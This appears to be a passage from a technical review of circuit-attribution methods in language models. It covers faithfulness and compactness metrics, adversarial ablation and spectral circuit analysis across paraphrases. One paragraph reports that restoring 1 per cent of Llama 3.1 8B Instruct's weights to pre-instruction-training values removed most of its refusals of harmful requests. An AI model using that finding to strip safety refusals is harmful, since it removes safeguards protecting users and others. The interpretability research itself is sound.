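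The paper acknowledges that CPR has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits. It adds a second measure, *compactness*, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. This share is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent of the units counts as much as the range from 10 to 100 per cent. For whole units, the learned ranking had a compactness of 0.48 on the test data, and ten-step integrated gradients had 0.47 on the validation data. Most of the learned method's lead on CPR therefore comes from larger logit differences rather than from smaller circuits that get the answer right. RelP and activation times gradient still did poorly on compactness, at 0.26 and 0.15, so CPR's flaws don't fully explain their low CPRs.

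The learned scores had a clearer advantage when the units were rows of weight matrices. The researchers looked for the weights that make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests, using the weights from before instruction training as the baseline. They restored 1 per cent of the weights to their baseline values, chosen either by learned scores or by a variant of integrated gradients. Restoring either set removed most refusals. But the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 47.5 with the gradient scores, compared with 71.7 with the learned scores. The gradient scores had picked out weights involved in refusal together with weights that the model needs for other things.

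### Adversarial ablation

MIB tests each circuit under a single ablation, which sets everything outside the circuit to its contrasting value. VPD, from Bushnaq and colleagues, uses a stricter test. It applies random masks and also *adversarial ablation*, which searches for the most damaging way to ablate the supposedly unneeded pieces.

If a circuit contains two of the positive edges in the four-edge network, ablating the other two edges gives a metric of 4, and the circuit looks more than sufficient. The adversarial test ablates only the third positive edge and leaves the −3 edge in place, which lowers the metric to 1. If the circuit contains just one positive edge, the ordinary test gives 2 and the adversarial test gives −1, which means the wrong answer would score higher than the right one.

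The princess example shows that the two tests can give very different results in a language model. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The set of six pieces described earlier raises it to 0.895 when all other pieces are ablated. When an adversary chooses how to ablate the others, the probability with the same six pieces falls below 0.0005, while the set of 150 pieces keeps it at 0.443.

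Both sets come from optimised masks, not gradient scores, so the example doesn't show how accurate those scores are. But it does show that passing one sufficiency test can mean very little. If we graded the two sets by the probability of "her" relative to the full model, as CPR does with logit differences, the six pieces would get 1.53 and the 150 pieces 0.76, even though the six fail as soon as other pieces are partly present.

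Adversarial ablation may be too strict, because it can put the network into states that no real text would produce. The six pieces could fail the test and still play a part in predicting "her". But in normal use the other pieces are always present, so a set that works only when they are all gone may not be what produces "her" in the intact model. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to combine explanations of many prompts into an account of the whole network. A piece that one prompt doesn't need may be essential for another, so each explanation should hold whether or not that piece is present.

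We could test gradient-based circuits in a similar way, by ablating random subsets of the edges outside the circuit instead of all of them. This would take only a few extra runs and would show whether a circuit's faithfulness depends on one particular ablation.

### Gradients that agree across paraphrases

All the rankings so far depend on a contrasting prompt, at least when we test them. *Beyond Patching* proposes a way to score units without one, called *spectral circuit analysis*. It assumes that prompts with the same meaning have gradients that share a few directions, and that whatever differs between them is noise from the wording. The method has three steps:

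1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for several paraphrases of each prompt, and average them.
2. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP matrices, find the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the variation in these averages, using singular value decomposition.
3. Score each unit by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how well the gradients of its layer's heads or MLP matrices agree across prompts.

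The method measures agreement by scaling every gradient to length 1, averaging them and taking the length of the average. Two identical gradients give 1, two perpendicular ones give 0.71 and two opposite ones give 0.

Like the score in Ye's study of small transformers, this score uses gradients with respect to weights rather than activation times gradient, and it has no sign or baseline. It therefore doesn't estimate the effect of removing a unit, and it can't tell a head that supports the right answer from one that opposes it.

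The paper reports that the method matched or beat methods from the EAP family on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. We can't compare these results with MIB's, because the paper tests whether the top-ranked units are necessary, while MIB tests whether they are sufficient. The paper's test replaces the activations of those units with corrupted ones, leaves the rest of the network intact and measures how quickly the metric changes.

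The assumption about paraphrases may also fail for some tasks. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses largely different edges for subject-verb prompts with different sentence templates. If the model uses different parts for two paraphrases, averaging their gradients treats a real difference in mechanism as noise.
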